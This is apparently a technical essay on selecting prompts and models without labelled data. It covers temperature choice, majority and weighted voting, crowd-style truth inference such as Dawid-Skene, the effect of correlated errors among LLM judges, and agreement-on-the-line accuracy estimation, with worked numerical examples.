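Du and colleagues list a range of good temperatures for each model. Based on those ranges, always using 0.7 would also have been within two points for 12 of the 13 models in mathematics. Always using 0.9 would have done the same for 12 models in programming, one more than TURN. In mathematics, TURN's advantage over the best fixed temperature is half a point, or one question in 200. However, nobody without labels would know to use 0.7 for mathematics and 0.9 for programming, and TURN adjusts the temperature automatically. It is most useful for an unusual model. Models fine-tuned for the task tended to do best at 0.9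 to 1.1, and general-purpose models at 0.5 to 0.7.

The rule also needs few sampled answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, 40 answers at each temperature were enough to reduce the average loss to 0.2 points. With only 10, the loss was 0.9 points, probably because a noisy entropy estimate can create a false bend in the curve.

But the user needs to see token probabilities and control the temperature, which some hosted models no longer allow. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 5, it warns that requests with a temperature setting succeed but the setting has no effect, so someone who compared five temperatures would be comparing five batches of samples from the same setting. Du and colleagues also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so their results are weak evidence about models that reason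 for much longer.

### One temperature or several

The best temperature differs between questions, so spreading the samples over several temperatures might help. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 samples at each of 12 temperatures from four small Qwen3 models, plus one greedy answer. The share of questions with at least one right sample was on average 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6. This took about 12 times the computation, but extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. On one set of 30 mathematics problems, the model solved no more problems with 13,312 samples at a single temperature than with 1,024, after they excluded lucky guesses.

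In the newer *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) found much less benefit from mixing temperatures. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models with up to 20 billion parameters. They then used known answers to calculate the best possible mixture of temperatures for each number of samples. This mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but most of that advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature vary with the number of samples.

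Part of their explanation is that splitting the samples between temperatures leaves fewer at each one. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, at which each sample has a 4% chance of being right, and each question's best temperature is useless for the other. If we have 50 samples per question and take 25 at each temperature, we solve each question with probability $1-0.96^{25} = 64\%$. If we instead take all 50 at a compromise temperature in between, where each sample has a 3% chance, the probability is $1-0.97^{50} = 78\%$. Splitting is better only if the compromise more than halves the chance per sample, and Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar difficulty usually share a temperature that doesn't lower it that much.

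Questions of very different difficulty share fewer good temperatures, but most questions don't affect the choice for a given number of samples. With 50 samples, a question with a 30% chance of being solved per sample will almost certainly be solved at any reasonable temperature, and one with a 0.01% chance almost certainly won't be. Only the questions in between can make one temperature better than another. A temperature tuned on a source task could therefore work on a target task with a different mix of easy and hard questions. Orly and colleagues tested this by reweighting questions within the same benchmark, but did not test a change of subject. The chosen temperatures usually lost less than 10%.

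Both studies count a question as solved if any sample is right, so their results apply when a checker can find the right sample. In a vote, mixing temperatures can make the result worse. Suppose the right answer gets 45% of samples at a low temperature and its main rival gets 35%, but at a high temperature they get 20% and 40%. A vote at the low temperature converges on the right answer. In an equal mixture the shares are 32.5% and 37.5%, so the vote converges on the wrong one. With other numbers, mixing would correct a wrong vote, and without labels we can't tell whether it will help or hurt. For voting, the evidence better supports a single temperature near the turning point. With a checker but no labels for tuning, spreading samples evenly across temperatures is a reasonable hedge, since Orly and colleagues found it only somewhat worse than a well-tuned single temperature.

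### Whether to vote at all

The turning-point rule assumes that the user has already decided to draw many samples. It doesn't show whether voting would beat greedy decoding, because the entropy curve would be the same if every majority answer were wrong. High agreement among the samples doesn't show this either, unless the user also knows how widely the wrong answers are spread.

Voting sometimes does worse than a single answer. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), a model looked for errors in tables of data, and a vote over three samples at a temperature of 0.7 had an F1 of 0.178, compared with 0.191 for the single-answer baseline. The three samples also averaged 0.178 individually, so voting recovered none of the F1 lost by sampling at a higher temperature. The samples differed but tended to miss the same errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives another reason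 to expect less from voting when a task takes many steps: one wrong action early on, such as searching for the wrong person, can spoil everything after it.

As with any two candidates, a few labels are most useful on the questions where the vote and the greedy answer differ. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting corrected and newly introduced errors separately. Suppose the two methods differ on 18 of 200 questions, and an expert finds the vote right on 9, the greedy answer right on 4 and neither right on 5. The vote corrects nine errors and introduces four, so it is 2.5 points more accurate on these 200 questions. That isn't strong evidence that it will do better on new questions, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time.

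## Treating prompts and models as crowd workers

Majority voting gives every answer the same weight. That is reasonable for repeated samples from one prompt, because no sample is more reliable than another, but prompts and models can differ a lot in accuracy. People who collect labels from crowds of online workers have the same problem, and many of them use truth inference, which estimates each worker's accuracy and the true answers together. Truth inference can identify one expert among weaker answerers without an answer key, but it normally assumes that answerers make mistakes independently, and language models often make the same mistakes.

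### Finding an expert from agreement

Suppose three prompts answer the same yes/no questions. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Their errors are independent, and each prompt is as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no. A majority vote is right whenever at least two prompts are:

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 79.2\%.$$

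The vote is 11 points less accurate than the first prompt alone, because the two weak prompts sometimes outvote it when it is right.

A weighted vote avoids this. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that for independent answerers to yes/no questions, no rule is more accurate than a vote in which an answerer with accuracy $p$ has the weight

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The expert's weight is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. The weak prompts have $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ each, or 0.81 together, so the weighted vote always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time. If all the answerers are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the best rule is a majority vote.

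In this example the weighted vote is no better than the expert alone. Ai and colleagues show that it beats the best answerer only if that answerer has less weight than all the others combined. It would take six prompts, each with 60% accuracy, to outweigh our expert. They could overrule it only if all six agreed, and adding them would raise accuracy from 90% to 90.1%. On questions with four options, three such prompts would be enough to outweigh the expert, because independent answerers seldom pick the same wrong option.

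The weights depend on accuracies that we don't know, but we can work them out from how often the prompts agree. Two prompts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is $A_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. This rearranges to

$$(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1) = 2A_{12}-1.$$

The expert agrees with each weak prompt 58% of the time, and the weak prompts agree with each other 52% of the time. The right-hand side is therefore 0.16 for the two pairs that include the expert and 0.04 for the third pair. If we multiply the first two equations together and divide by the third, everything except the expert's accuracy cancels:

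$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64.$$

So $2p_1 - 1 = 0.8$ and the expert's accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives 0.2 for each weak prompt, which is an accuracy of 60%. The square root could also be −0.8, which gives the mirror-image solution, but we rule that out by assuming that the prompts do better than chance.

This calculation needs a lot of questions because it divides by a number close to zero. With 100 questions, there is about a 30% chance that the two weak prompts will agree on fewer than half of them, and the formula then involves the square root of a negative number. With 10,000 questions, the measured agreement of the weak pair is typically off by half a percentage point. Measuring it as 51.5% or 52.5% instead of 52% changes the expert's estimated accuracy to 96% or 86%, respectively.

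### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method is from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who used it to combine diagnoses from several doctors. It assumes that every question has a hidden true answer and that every worker has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each possible truth. For example, a prompt treated as a worker might flag 70% of malicious command sequences and 5% of safe ones. The method also assumes that the workers' answers are independent given the true answer.

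The confusion matrix is useful because it separates bias from knowledge. A prompt that calls every sequence safe might be right 95% of the time, but its answers carry no information because they are the same for safe and malicious sequences, so the model gives them no weight.

The method estimates the confusion matrices and the true answers in turn:

1. For each question, take the share of votes for an answer as the probability that it is true, or simply start from the majority answer.
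2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and calculate each worker's confusion matrix from them.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, give the formulas for the simplest version, which replaces each confusion matrix with a single accuracy. The second step sets a worker's accuracy $p_i$ to the average probability of the answers that worker gave. The third step is the weighted vote from the previous example. If $y_j$ is the probability that the answer to question $j$ is yes, then

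$$\ln\frac{y_j}{1-y_j} = \sum_{i \text{ says yes}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ says no}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

We can follow the process for the three prompts, starting from their majority answers and assuming enough questions to ignore chance:

| Round | Expert's estimated accuracy | Each weak prompt's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% |
| 10 | 78% | 63% |
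| Eventually | 90% | 60% |

In the first round, the expert looks only slightly better than the others because the majority answers are often wrong. By the sixth round, its weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two, and from then on the method picks the expert's answer whenever the three disagree. The answers stop improving at that point, but the accuracy estimates take much longer to settle. A user who wants to know how accurate each prompt is should therefore not stop after a fixed ten rounds.

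Gao and Zhou warn that an accuracy estimate can never change again once it reaches 0% or 100%, so they keep all estimates slightly inside those limits.

Researchers have already applied the crowd-worker model to language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes giving every model or prompt variant its own confusion matrix, as if each were a separate worker. In *WISE*, Cherian, Doyle and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to debates in which some models propose answers and others grade them, with separate error tables for the two roles. They still assume that the answers are independent, which is hard to defend after the first round because the models have then received feedback on their earlier answers.

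### Questions of different difficulty

Dawid and Skene's model treats all questions with the same true answer as equally hard. GLAD, a model from 2009, adds a difficulty for each question. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, give its formula, which we can write as

$$P(\text{worker } j \text{ is right on question } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j s_i}},$$

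where $a_j$ is the worker's ability and $s_i$ is a positive number that is smaller for harder questions. A worker with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time if $s_i = 1$ and 62% of the time if $s_i = 0.25$. For a worker with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 53%.

In GLAD, hard questions make everyone's accuracy approach 50%, but they never push a competent worker below 50%. GLAD therefore can't represent a common misconception, which most competent workers get wrong. The models that psychologists use for exams can, because they subtract difficulty from ability instead of multiplying. For example, a worker with an ability of 2 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 3. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted such models to crowd labels without the true answers. They recovered the workers' abilities well on five of six datasets, but the questions' difficulties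 less reliably. We should expect this for misconceptions, because without the true answers, a question that almost everyone gets wrong looks just like an easy one.

### Majority voting on human crowds

These models often fail to beat a majority vote even on the human crowds they were designed for. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared them on ten real datasets and found that most did worse than majority voting. Methods with confusion matrices had lower average accuracy than the vote. GLAD ranked third among the existing methods, but it took over three hours on a dataset with 569,000 labels, while the vote took 3.5 seconds.

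Truth inference helps most when there are three or fewer labels per question, or when many workers guess or cheat. Gao and Zhou construct a crowd of mostly random guessers, in which adding workers never makes majority voting reliable but makes the Dawid-Skene method's error rate fall exponentially. But in the data Li and colleagues consider typical, each question has five or more labels and most workers are careful, so majority voting is hard to improve on. Li and colleagues did beat it significantly with their own method, which weights workers by their estimated error rates but gives everyone a minimum weight. The minimum probably helps because it keeps the method from ignoring a worker whose error rate it estimated badly.

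Newer results are similar. The models that Wullschleger and colleagues tested were the best on four of six datasets, but only by small margins. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of lookalike animals, where a confusion matrix can learn that workers regularly mistake one species for another. It can't learn such errors on multiple-choice questions, because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next.

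Prompts resemble a typical human crowd in that we can easily get five or more decent answers to each question. Every prompt can also answer every question, whereas the workers in one of the six datasets labelled only 34 items each on average. Having more answers from each prompt should make estimates of its accuracy more precise, but those estimates can still be wrong if the prompts' errors aren't independent.

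### What copies do to the estimates

Suppose that the two weak prompts always give the same answers, perhaps because one is a light rewording of the other. Each is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with the expert on 58% of the questions. But now they agree with each other on all of them, so $2A_{23}-1$ rises from 0.04 to 1, and the same formula gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{1} = 0.0256, \qquad (2p_2-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 1}{0.16} = 1.$$

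It rates the weak prompts at 100% and the expert at 58%. The repeated estimation steps make the same mistake from the first round, because the copies always form the majority and so their estimated accuracy stays at 100%.

Both the weighted vote and the majority vote now follow the copies and are right 60% of the time, worse than the 70% expected from picking one of the three prompts at random. A user who trusted the accuracy estimates would also discard the expert.

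Partly correlated errors are enough to cause this. If the errors of the two weak prompts have a correlation of 0.125 (where 0 means independent and 1 means identical), the prompts agree 58% of the time instead of 52%. All three pairs then agree equally often, and the formula gives every prompt an estimated accuracy of 70%. With any higher correlation, it ranks the weak prompts above the expert.

Knowing the true accuracies doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ten identical prompts, each 60% accurate, say yes and the expert says no. If we treat the ten as independent, their answers give odds of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1 in favour of yes. The expert's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of no, so yes seems about six times as probable as no. But ten copies provide only as much evidence as one, 1.5 to 1, so no is six times as probable as yes.

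Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that this kind of error can persist however many judges we add. In their clearest example, the judges split about evenly between yes and no when the truth is no. When the truth is yes, most of them agree with each other, but they are as likely to agree on no as on yes. Any single judge is no better than a coin flip, and a method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes. But with enough judges, a method that accounts for the pattern is almost always right, because broad agreement on either answer means the truth is yes. The example is artificial, but they prove a similar result for judges who are each somewhat better than chance.

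### How correlated language models are

Besides the 71 models discussed at the start, Kim and colleagues tested 349 open models on about 12,000 questions, most of them with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Among the 71 models, coming from the same company was associated with an increase of only 2 points in the rate of matching errors, while the predicted rate was 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the 349 open models, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture another 8, compared with 5 for higher accuracy. Models from different companies can also be closely related. One Google model and one from the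 company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how such correlations affect a vote. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged 1,000 items from four datasets. In two of the datasets, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in the fourth, the better of two chatbot responses.

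| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best judge | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot responses | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene was no more accurate than the majority vote on three of the four tasks and only slightly better on the other. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items barely helped either. Kohli concludes that nine judges are not worth using. But on the first task, where the nine judges averaged 67.5%, the majority vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random.

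To express how much the judges duplicate each other, Kohli converts the average correlation between their errors, $\bar\phi$, into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, this gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$. Kohli recommends calculating this number for every panel, but that requires knowing which answers are wrong. Without labels, we can only measure it on a source task and hope that the target task is similar.

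Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the number between 2.1 and 2.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9, as did keeping only the best judge from each company. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Kohli made each change to all nine judges at once, so these tests don't show what happens when a panel combines several prompts. But a single model has the same misconceptions whichever prompt it is given, so its answers to different prompts will probably be more correlated than answers from different models.

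One explanation for shared errors is that some questions are harder than others, which GLAD is designed to model. Kohli grouped items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed on them and found that, on the first task, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the actual vote and the vote expected if errors were independent, or 13.5% with finer groups. This probably understates the role of difficulty, since the questions people disagree on aren't always the ones that are hard for models.

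The results also depend on what counts as the correct answer, which on the first three tasks was the majority opinion of those annotators. On the first task, about half of the sentence pairs that all nine judges got "wrong" were ones they called contradictions and most annotators did not. The judges may have understood "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did. But for a user who wants labels that match human judgment, a shared misreading of the instructions does as much harm as a shared factual error.

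The same thing happened in *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnosed why students had gone wrong in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues, for example through a misunderstood concept or a slip in arithmetic. The study measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between models, but only 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the consensus of two human experts. All three models tended to diagnose misunderstood concepts where the experts did not. Giving a newer Gemini model the maximum amount of reasoning made no difference.

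If answerers are independent and have symmetric errors, the kappa between any two of them is the product of their kappas with the truth, which generalizes the formula for the three prompts. For three models with kappas of about 0.77 between them, truth inference would therefore give each a kappa with the truth of roughly $\sqrt{0.77} \approx 0.88$, far above the 0.52 to 0.60 that Cohn and colleagues found.

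The two experts initially had a kappa of only 0.588 with each other, but using that figure as the human benchmark is too generous to the models. The experts disagreed on 29 dialogues and settled them by discussion. If the discussion favoured each expert about equally often, each expert's own labels matched the consensus on about 85 of the 100 dialogues, a kappa of nearly 0.8. The sample is small, and Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many dialogues that were hard to classify, so agreement with people might be higher on ordinary ones.

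### Correcting for a small number of questions

Even when judges' errors are independent, a confusion matrix has many entries to estimate. On a five-point scale, each judge's matrix has 25, and with only 50 items most of them have fewer than five observations. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the matrix with five numbers per judge. One measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the other four are the levels of quality at which the judge moves from one rating to the next. The method can therefore correct for a strict or lenient judge and give little weight to one who rates almost at random.

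Ahn tested it with five models as judges of summaries, chatbot replies and translations. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings, averaged over random samples of 50 items:

| Method | Summaries | Chatbot replies | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.402 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.529 | 0.678 | 0.399 |
| GLAD | 0.543 | 0.680 | 0.405 |
| AGORA | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.409 |

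AGORA was the best method on all three, but only by small margins. It may be more useful for choosing a judge than for combining several. Across 14 models, the weights it assigned without labels had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.82 with how well each model's ratings matched human ratings.

We can use AGORA only if we already know that the answers lie on a scale from worse to better. It has no such advantage on yes/no questions, where a confusion matrix already has only two independent entries. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given an item's quality, and Ahn leaves dependence between judges to future work.

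Ahn also proposes a label-free check for whether weighting the judges will help. It measures how unevenly the judges agree, by taking each judge's average correlation with the others and dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. In 60 random groups of judges, a higher value went with a larger gain over the plain average. But the value also rises when some judges are copies of each other. If half of the true answers are yes, the value for our expert and two weak prompts is about 0.24 when their errors are independent and 0.45 when the weak prompts are identical. Someone relying on the check would therefore have the most reason to weight the judges when the weak prompts are identical, which is when weighting does the most harm.

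### Counting related answerers once

Other methods model the dependence. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and allow this to differ depending on whether the true answer is yes or no. If it doesn't differ, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the correlations. If it does, the rule must also depend on which pairs of judges agree. Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than Dawid-Skene and majority voting on three real tasks with six judges. The method handles only yes/no answers. With twenty prompts, it must estimate 380 pair strengths if they depend on the true answer, two for each of the 190 pairs.

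*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) takes a simpler approach, dividing one vote among the answerers in a related group. If six of them use the same underlying model, each gets a sixth of a vote. When nobody knows which models are related, the method groups answerers that agree with each other more than a chosen threshold. It then estimates their accuracies as Dawid-Skene does.

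The test used 13 answerers built from five small open models. Six used Llama 3.2 with different prompts or additions and were 43 to 49% accurate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. Four used Qwen 2.5 and were 76 to 83% accurate. The table gives average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a school science test.

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
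| Dawid-Skene | 50.0% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| One vote per underlying model | 71.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best answerer, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

On MMLU, Dawid-Skene made the same mistake as in the example with copies. Its answers matched the most common answer of the six Llama-based answerers on 98.8% of the questions, and it ranked those six as the most reliable. It was less accurate than picking one of the 13 answerers at random, which would average 59.5%. The same software beat the majority vote on simulated answerers with independent errors, so dependent errors caused the failure on MMLU. Giving each underlying model one vote raised accuracy by nine points over the majority vote, and Berti-Equille found a gain of three points on 10,000 questions. A version that groups answerers by agreement also produced a ranking with a rank correlation of 0.94 with their true accuracy,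 compared with −0.62 for Dawid-Skene.

Two second-order methods from Ai and colleagues did not help here. They use how often answerers agree to estimate weights without labels. They scored 63.9% and 58.7% on MMLU, and both were significantly worse than a majority vote on TruthfulQA. Ai and colleagues report consistent gains over majority voting in their own tests, where the answerers were separate models rather than several versions of the same one.

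Counting a group once usually helps only if the group is weak. Berti-Equille tried hundreds of smaller combinations of the 13 answerers. On MMLU, giving each model one vote beat the majority vote in 98% of random combinations where the largest group was not the most accurate, typically by ten points. It lost in 84% of those where the largest group was the most accurate, typically by three points. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best answerer raised the majority vote's accuracy from 61% to 81%, but the corrected vote stayed at about 71% because it treated the copies as a single answerer.

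We can therefore use this correction well only if we know whether the answerers that agree most are better or worse than the rest, which is close to what we wanted to find out. Berti-Equille tested two statistics that might show this without labels, but neither did much better than guessing across all four benchmarks. Looking for shared errors doesn't work either, because we have to use the current estimate of the truth to judge what counts as an error. If a group of related answerers dominates that estimate, its members appear to make no errors.

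The correction also does little for someone choosing among prompts for a single model. All the prompts then belong to the same group and get equal weights, so the weighted vote becomes a majority vote. Grouping by agreement can still separate near-identical prompts from the others, but it also gives less weight to good prompts that agree because they are right. In the simulation with independent answerers, this lowered accuracy to 98.3%, from 99.2% for Dawid-Skene.

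Picking the answerer that was most accurate on 20 labelled questions beat every method of combining the answerers' responses on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, almost all the answerers were right anyway. A good answerer was easy to find in this group because accuracies on MMLU ranged from 43 to 83%, a far wider spread than the few points that often separate prompts.

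## Estimating accuracy on a new task with agreement-on-the-line

Someone with no labels for the target task may have plenty for a source task, and can measure every candidate's accuracy there. The candidates will usually be less accurate on the target task, but without labels it is hard to know by how much. A method called agreement-on-the-line estimates the drop in accuracy from the drop in how often the candidates agree with each other. It has worked well for many image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, but there is almost no evidence on whether it works for prompts.

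### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar and unfamiliar data. For example, they trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on new photographs with and without artificial fog. A straight line predicted a model's accuracy on the foggy photographs from its accuracy on the clear ones, accounting for 99% of the variation across 790 models ($R^2$ = 0.99). The fit was nearly as good for satellite images taken several years after the training images.

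Modern neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line. Training a model for less time or on less data moved it to a different point on that line.

The line is straight only if we first convert each accuracy to a probit, written $\Phi^{-1}$. This is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, and 84% has a probit of about 1. The conversion is useful because accuracy can't go above 100%, so a straight line in ordinary percentages would have to stop somewhere. Take a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5:

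| Source accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.5 | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63% |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 51% |

The shift is the same for every model on the probit scale, but it lowers the best model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and the worst model's by 19.

In these experiments, the source and target data had the same possible labels, and only the inputs changed. This is a narrower kind of transfer than moving between tasks, such as from comparing numbers to judging shell commands. Drawing the line also requires target accuracies, so someone without labels cannot use it by itself.

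### Getting the line from agreement

In 2022, researchers found a way to draw the line without labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, and found that agreement on the source data predicted agreement on the target data along a line with almost the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) writes the two relations as

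$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b,$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target agreement}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source agreement}) + b,$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ in both. The simplest version of the method, ALine-S, has five steps:

1. Collect at least three candidates, preferably with a wide range of accuracies, and run them all on both datasets.
2. Calculate the agreement of every pair on the source data and on the target data. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs.
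3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a straight line by least squares.
4. Check the fit. The 2024 study treats the estimates as unreliable if $R^2$ is 0.95 or less.
5. Convert each candidate's source accuracy to a probit, multiply by the slope, add the intercept and convert back.

Suppose three pairs of candidates agree on 88%, 85% and 80% of the source questions, and on 75.0%, 70.4% and 63.4% of the target questions. The probit of each pair's agreement rate is 0.5 lower on the target questions, so the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A candidate with a source accuracy of 90% therefore has an estimated target accuracy of $\Phi(1.28 - 0.5) = \Phi(0.78)$, or about 78%.

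Now suppose the candidates' accuracy falls just as far, but they agree as often on the target questions as on the source questions. The fitted line then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so the method wrongly returns 90%. This happens if the candidates all make the same new mistakes on the target data, because the method can detect a drop in accuracy only if their new mistakes differ.

Even with independent errors, the two lines need not match exactly. If the accuracy of two independent candidates on yes/no questions falls from 90% to 78%, their agreement falls from 82% to 66%, and the probits of accuracy and agreement both drop by about 0.5. But if their accuracy falls from 80% to 63%, its probit again drops by about 0.5, while the probit of their agreement drops by only about 0.4. Researchers have observed that the lines match on many datasets, but this doesn't follow from the definitions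 of accuracy and agreement.

### What the line adds to the choice

If the fitted line has a positive slope, ALine-S ranks the candidates in the same order as their source accuracies, so it picks the same candidate a user would have picked without measuring agreement. The method is still useful for deciding whether to trust that ranking, since a poor fit suggests that source accuracy may not carry over to the new task. It also estimates whether the top candidate is accurate enough to use.

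A line that fits well can still rank two candidates wrongly if their accuracies are close. Suppose the candidates' target accuracies centre on 78%, with about two thirds of them between 61% and 90%, and the accuracy line has an $R^2$ of 0.98. A typical candidate's accuracy is then about two percentage points above or below the line. If the line predicts that one candidate will be two points more accurate than another, there is about a 25% chance that the first will actually be less accurate. Decent prompts for a strong model often differ by two points or less.

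Candidates of different kinds may also follow different lines. In one of the datasets Miller and colleagues used, models identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Models pretrained on a large general set of pictures followed a different line from those trained from scratch. A candidate on the higher line can be more accurate on the target data than one on the lower line, even if it is less accurate on the source data. A user comparing prompts with probes and fine-tuned models should therefore not assume that they all share one line.

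ALine-D, the other version of the method, can change the ranking because it also uses how each particular pair agrees on the target data. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the probits of candidate $i$'s source and target accuracy, and let $S_{ij}$ and $T_{ij}$ be the probits of its agreement with candidate $j$. Subtracting the agreement relation from the accuracy relation removes the intercept and gives

$$\frac{t_i+t_j}{2} \approx T_{ij} + a\left(\frac{s_i+s_j}{2} - S_{ij}\right).$$

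Everything on the right is known, since $a$ comes from the fitted line. Each pair gives one such equation, and ALine-D finds the target accuracies that fit all the equations best.

Suppose candidates A, B and C each score 90% on the source data, each pair agrees on 85% of it, and a fit over a larger pool gave a slope of 1. On the target questions, A and B agree 75% of the time, and C agrees with each of them 65% of the time. ALine-S would give all three the same accuracy estimate, while ALine-D would estimate 82% for A and B and 63% for C.

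That may be right, or C may be the only one that performs well on the new data while A and B make the same mistakes. Copied sources cause the same problem in truth inference, and ALine-D does not solve it. In the 2024 tests, ALine-D's estimates were not consistently more accurate than ALine-S's, so it is safer to use the source ranking and to check some answers by hand if the two versions differ widely.

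### Fine-tuned models need the right kind of variety

The networks in the 2022 work were trained from scratch for a long time, and even small differences between training runs led them to make different mistakes. Most people now briefly fine-tune a foundation model, a large model already trained on a huge amount of general data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tested whether models fine-tuned this way still differ enough for the method to work.

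The researchers fine-tuned a single model many times, changing one thing at a time. They gave the final layer different random starting values, shuffled the order of the training examples, or trained each version on a different random 10% of the data. They also varied the length of training so that the versions' accuracies covered a wide range. The table shows the average error of ALine-D's estimates.

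| What differed between versions | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the final layer | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Order of the training data | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

These errors are percentages of the true score, not percentage points. If a model's true accuracy on the corrupted pictures were 60%, an error of 14.64% would be about 9 points and an error of 37.01% would be about 22 points.

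In these tests, the agreement line matched the accuracy line only for the versions with different starting values. The other versions agreed nearly as often on the target data as on the source data, so their agreement lines were close to the diagonal and the accuracy estimates were too high. This is probably because brief fine-tuning changes a model very little, and on unfamiliar data all the versions rely on what they learned before fine-tuning. All three kinds of variation worked when the researchers trained a network from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data.

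Random starting values did not always give the lowest error. For linear classifiers that judged sentence pairs from GPT-2's activations, the error was 5.3% with different subsets, 5.9% with different starting values and 6.7% with shuffled data. All three kinds of variation also worked when GPT-2 wrote its answers as free text instead of marking a passage in the source document. The researchers suggest that the larger number of possible answers gives the models more ways to differ. The free-text models had no new final layer, so the researchers randomized the small set of extra weights that they trained.

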